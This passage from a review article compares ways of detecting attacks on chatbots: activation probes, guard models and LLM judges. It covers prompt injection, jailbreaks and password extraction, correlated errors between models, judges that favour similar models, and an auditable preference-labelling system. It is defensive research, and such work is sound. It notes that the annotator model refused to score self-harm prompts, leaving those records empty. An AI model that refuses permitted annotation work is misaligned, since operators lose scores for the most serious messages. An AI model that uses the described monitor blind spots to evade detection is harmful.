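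The two smallest models did worst, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion one. The 70-billion model's run was incomplete, because it used only 299 of the roughly 10,000 prompts in one dataset. The 8-billion Llama's probe caught 98.9 per cent of a set of instructions hidden in tool output. The 70-billion model's probe caught 28.7 or 64.8 per cent of them, depending on the layer, and the smallest Qwen's caught none.

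Results also varied widely between datasets. The next table compares the probe's accuracy on each dataset's official test split, after training on the same source, with its accuracy when trained without that source. The two columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Source included in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
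| Qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Fomin's explanation is that a probe can learn where a prompt comes from instead of what makes it malicious. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so any formatting peculiar to one of them predicts the label. A second classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89 per cent of the time. The problem also occurs in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On five such datasets, the loss was 12.5 points.

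The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Fomin broke the activations down into more interpretable components and found that 14 of the 50 with the largest weights lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when a particular dataset was left out. Removing these 14 components changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, because others carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

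When Fomin left out whole attack categories, accuracy on harmful requests fell further, from 71 to 45 per cent. The best blocking threshold also varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

### Whether activations beat written judgments

Fomin also compared the Llama-3.1-8B probe with two guard models, Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion), and with Llama-3.1-8B itself as a judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows the percentage of attacks each competitor caught, alongside the percentage the probe caught with its threshold set to match that competitor's false alarm rate.

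| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe | Llama Guard 3 | Probe | Llama judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Jailbreak | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Instruction in outside text | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Instruction in tool output | – | 24.3 | – | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Password extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |
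| *False alarms* | *0.4* | *0.4* | *3.0* | *3.0* | *4.4* | *4.4* |

The probe was much better than the judge at finding hidden instructions but worse at recognising plainly harmful requests. Fomin claims in the summary that, at equal false alarm rates, probes beat all three competitors at detecting instructions in outside text. But according to the figures, Prompt Guard 2 did better than the probe, catching 37.3 per cent to its 20.5 per cent.

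The judge's 7.1 per cent also depends heavily on its prompt. On a smaller set of hidden instructions, the judge caught between 11 and 93 per cent with four different prompts. The prompt that caught 93 per cent is unusable in practice, because it also flagged 19 per cent of the harmless texts. The best usable prompt, which included three examples, caught 46.0 per cent with 3.5 per cent false alarms. The probe caught 68.2 per cent with 3.4 per cent false alarms, so 22 points is a fairer estimate of its lead than almost 58.

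The same 8-billion-parameter model supplied both the activations and the verdicts, so the result is good evidence that a trained probe can extract information that a short written answer leaves out. It isn't evidence that activations are better than written feature scores in general, because no competitor scored named properties and passed them to a fitted classifier. The judge gave only a one-word overall verdict, without reasoning, and Fomin didn't read the probabilities behind it. It had at most three examples, while the probe had trained on at least 90,000 labelled prompts. The judge was also small. In Subramanian's tests, a note to the evaluator misled a 4-billion-parameter chatbot in most cases and the commercial models in very few, so the judge's failures on hidden instructions may be weak evidence about how a larger annotator would perform.

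A classifier that uses four named scores might even generalize to new sources better than one that uses 4,096 activations, because the scores contain less information about formatting. Nobody has tested this. A fair test would use a large annotator to score named features on all 17 datasets, then fit the classifier with each dataset left out in turn. Most of the work would be the scoring. The clinical researchers, whose test conversations came from the same evaluation phase as their training data, could run a similar test by leaving out a medical case or a year group. Neither test would measure resistance to attackers who adapt, as Fomin also notes.

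### When models make the same mistakes

A detector is meant to catch what the guarded chatbot would get wrong. If the annotator and the chatbot each misread 10 per cent of disguised requests, and their errors are independent, both fail on 1 per cent. But if the annotator misreads 60 per cent of the requests that the chatbot misreads, both fail on 6 per cent. If a third model supplies the reference labels, it could share the same errors, and a test against its labels would then count those errors as correct.

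*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

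The overlap grew with accuracy. In the first collection, the regression implies 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 per cent if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company added only two points. In the second collection, having the same company added seven points and having the same architecture added eight. But choosing another provider doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

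Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models agree often simply by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two models that are right 90 per cent of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1/3, or 0.813. If they actually agree on 90 per cent of the questions, κ is 0.46. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their chosen answers. Among 130 models, κ between models of similar accuracy from different developers rose with accuracy.

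Part of this trend may come from faulty answer keys. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and these cases make up a growing share of recorded errors as real errors become rarer. A similar problem affects Kim and colleagues' third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well resumes fitted jobs. This dataset is the closest of the three to feature scoring. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models, but an error in a human rating shifts every model's deviation by the same amount. If the human errors varied as much as each model's own, the correlation would be 0.5 even between models with independent errors.

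Larger models can share more of their errors and still be better annotators. Suppose two small models each miss 30 per cent of attacks and share half of these misses, while two large models each miss 10 per cent and share 80 per cent of theirs. The two small models would both miss the same 15 per cent of attacks, and the two large ones the same 8 per cent. If their errors were independent, these figures would be 9 and 1 per cent, so a second large model adds much less protection than its accuracy suggests.

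Voting among models has the same limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models probably also account for part of the shortfall.

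Similarity also distorts tests in which one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and marks was 0.65 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter version, so the larger Llama was less biased but still favored similar models. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models that are less accurate than they are, because they mark shared mistakes as correct.

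Dissimilar models can be useful sources of training labels. In 12 pairs of a small labeller and a larger student, the students gained more on tasks where the two had made different errors. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models from early 2025 or earlier.

The best protection is to measure how much the detectors' errors overlap on human-labelled attacks, and to choose a second detector that makes different errors from the first. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4 per cent of harmful requests but only 15.2 per cent of password extractions. Prompt Guard 2, which has about a hundredth as many parameters, caught 36.7 per cent and 100 per cent respectively. Blocking whatever either model flagged would catch at least 97.4 per cent of the harmful requests and all of the password extractions, with at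 most 3.4 per cent false alarms.

### A traceable decision can still be wrong

Recording the scores and rules behind a decision makes errors easier to find. Lyu and Rahmani built their labelling system for this purpose. It compares two replies to the same request and produces a preference label, which identifies the better reply and is used to train a chatbot. The rules assign each reply one of five verdicts, ranked from 4 for helpful compliance to 0 for harmful compliance, and the higher-ranked reply wins. The system stores the attributes, the rule applied and the verdicts, so anyone can recompute the label without calling the language model again.

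The recomputation reproduced all 465 labels in the training set and the decisions to exclude 16 other pairs. A program also proved that no two rules can give the same reply different verdicts. In one recorded case, a user asked about boring and entertaining advertisements for lawyers. One reply discussed them and the other declined. In the record, the topic is marked as harmless and the second reply as a refusal, and the preference follows from these. A reader who disagrees can dispute the topic, the refusal, the rule or the ranking separately.

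But the recomputation takes the attributes as given. Suppose a user asks why a nineteenth-century medicine poisoned patients, and one reply explains why while the other refuses. The topic counts as sensitive, the historical framing is explicit, and the user doesn't want a method or steps. The table shows what happens if the annotator wrongly records that the user does want them.

| Recorded: asks for steps | Explanation | Refusal | Preferred reply |
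|---|---|---|---|
| No (correct) | Helpful compliance, 4 | Unjustified refusal, 1 | Explanation |
| Yes (wrong) | Harmful compliance, 0 | Justified refusal, 3 | Refusal |

A single wrong attribute reverses the label, and every recomputation returns the same wrong result. Because the system uses one description of the request for both replies, the error affects both verdicts. The model made such an error on 43 of the 152 prompts that raters said did not ask for steps, recording that they did. Lyu and Rahmani didn't measure how often such errors changed a label, and they had no human ratings for the attributes that describe the replies.

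They also had the same language model judge replies directly, without attributes. It judged 443 pairs and reversed 93 of the labels. The record shows how the rules produced each disputed label, but nobody had established whether the label or the model's verdict was right. The agreement on the other 350 pairs is weak confirmation, since the same model supplied both the attributes and the verdicts.

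The annotator also failed to return usable attributes for eight of the 200 prompts in the human comparison. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, and the model refused them and encouraged the user to seek help. That response would suit a chatbot, but here it leaves the classifier without scores for some of the most serious messages. The failure rate was 36 per cent in this group, compared with 4 per cent overall. If such messages made up one in 1,000 on a live platform, a random check of 200 messages would miss them all about four times out of five, so the operator would have to sample sensitive topics separately.
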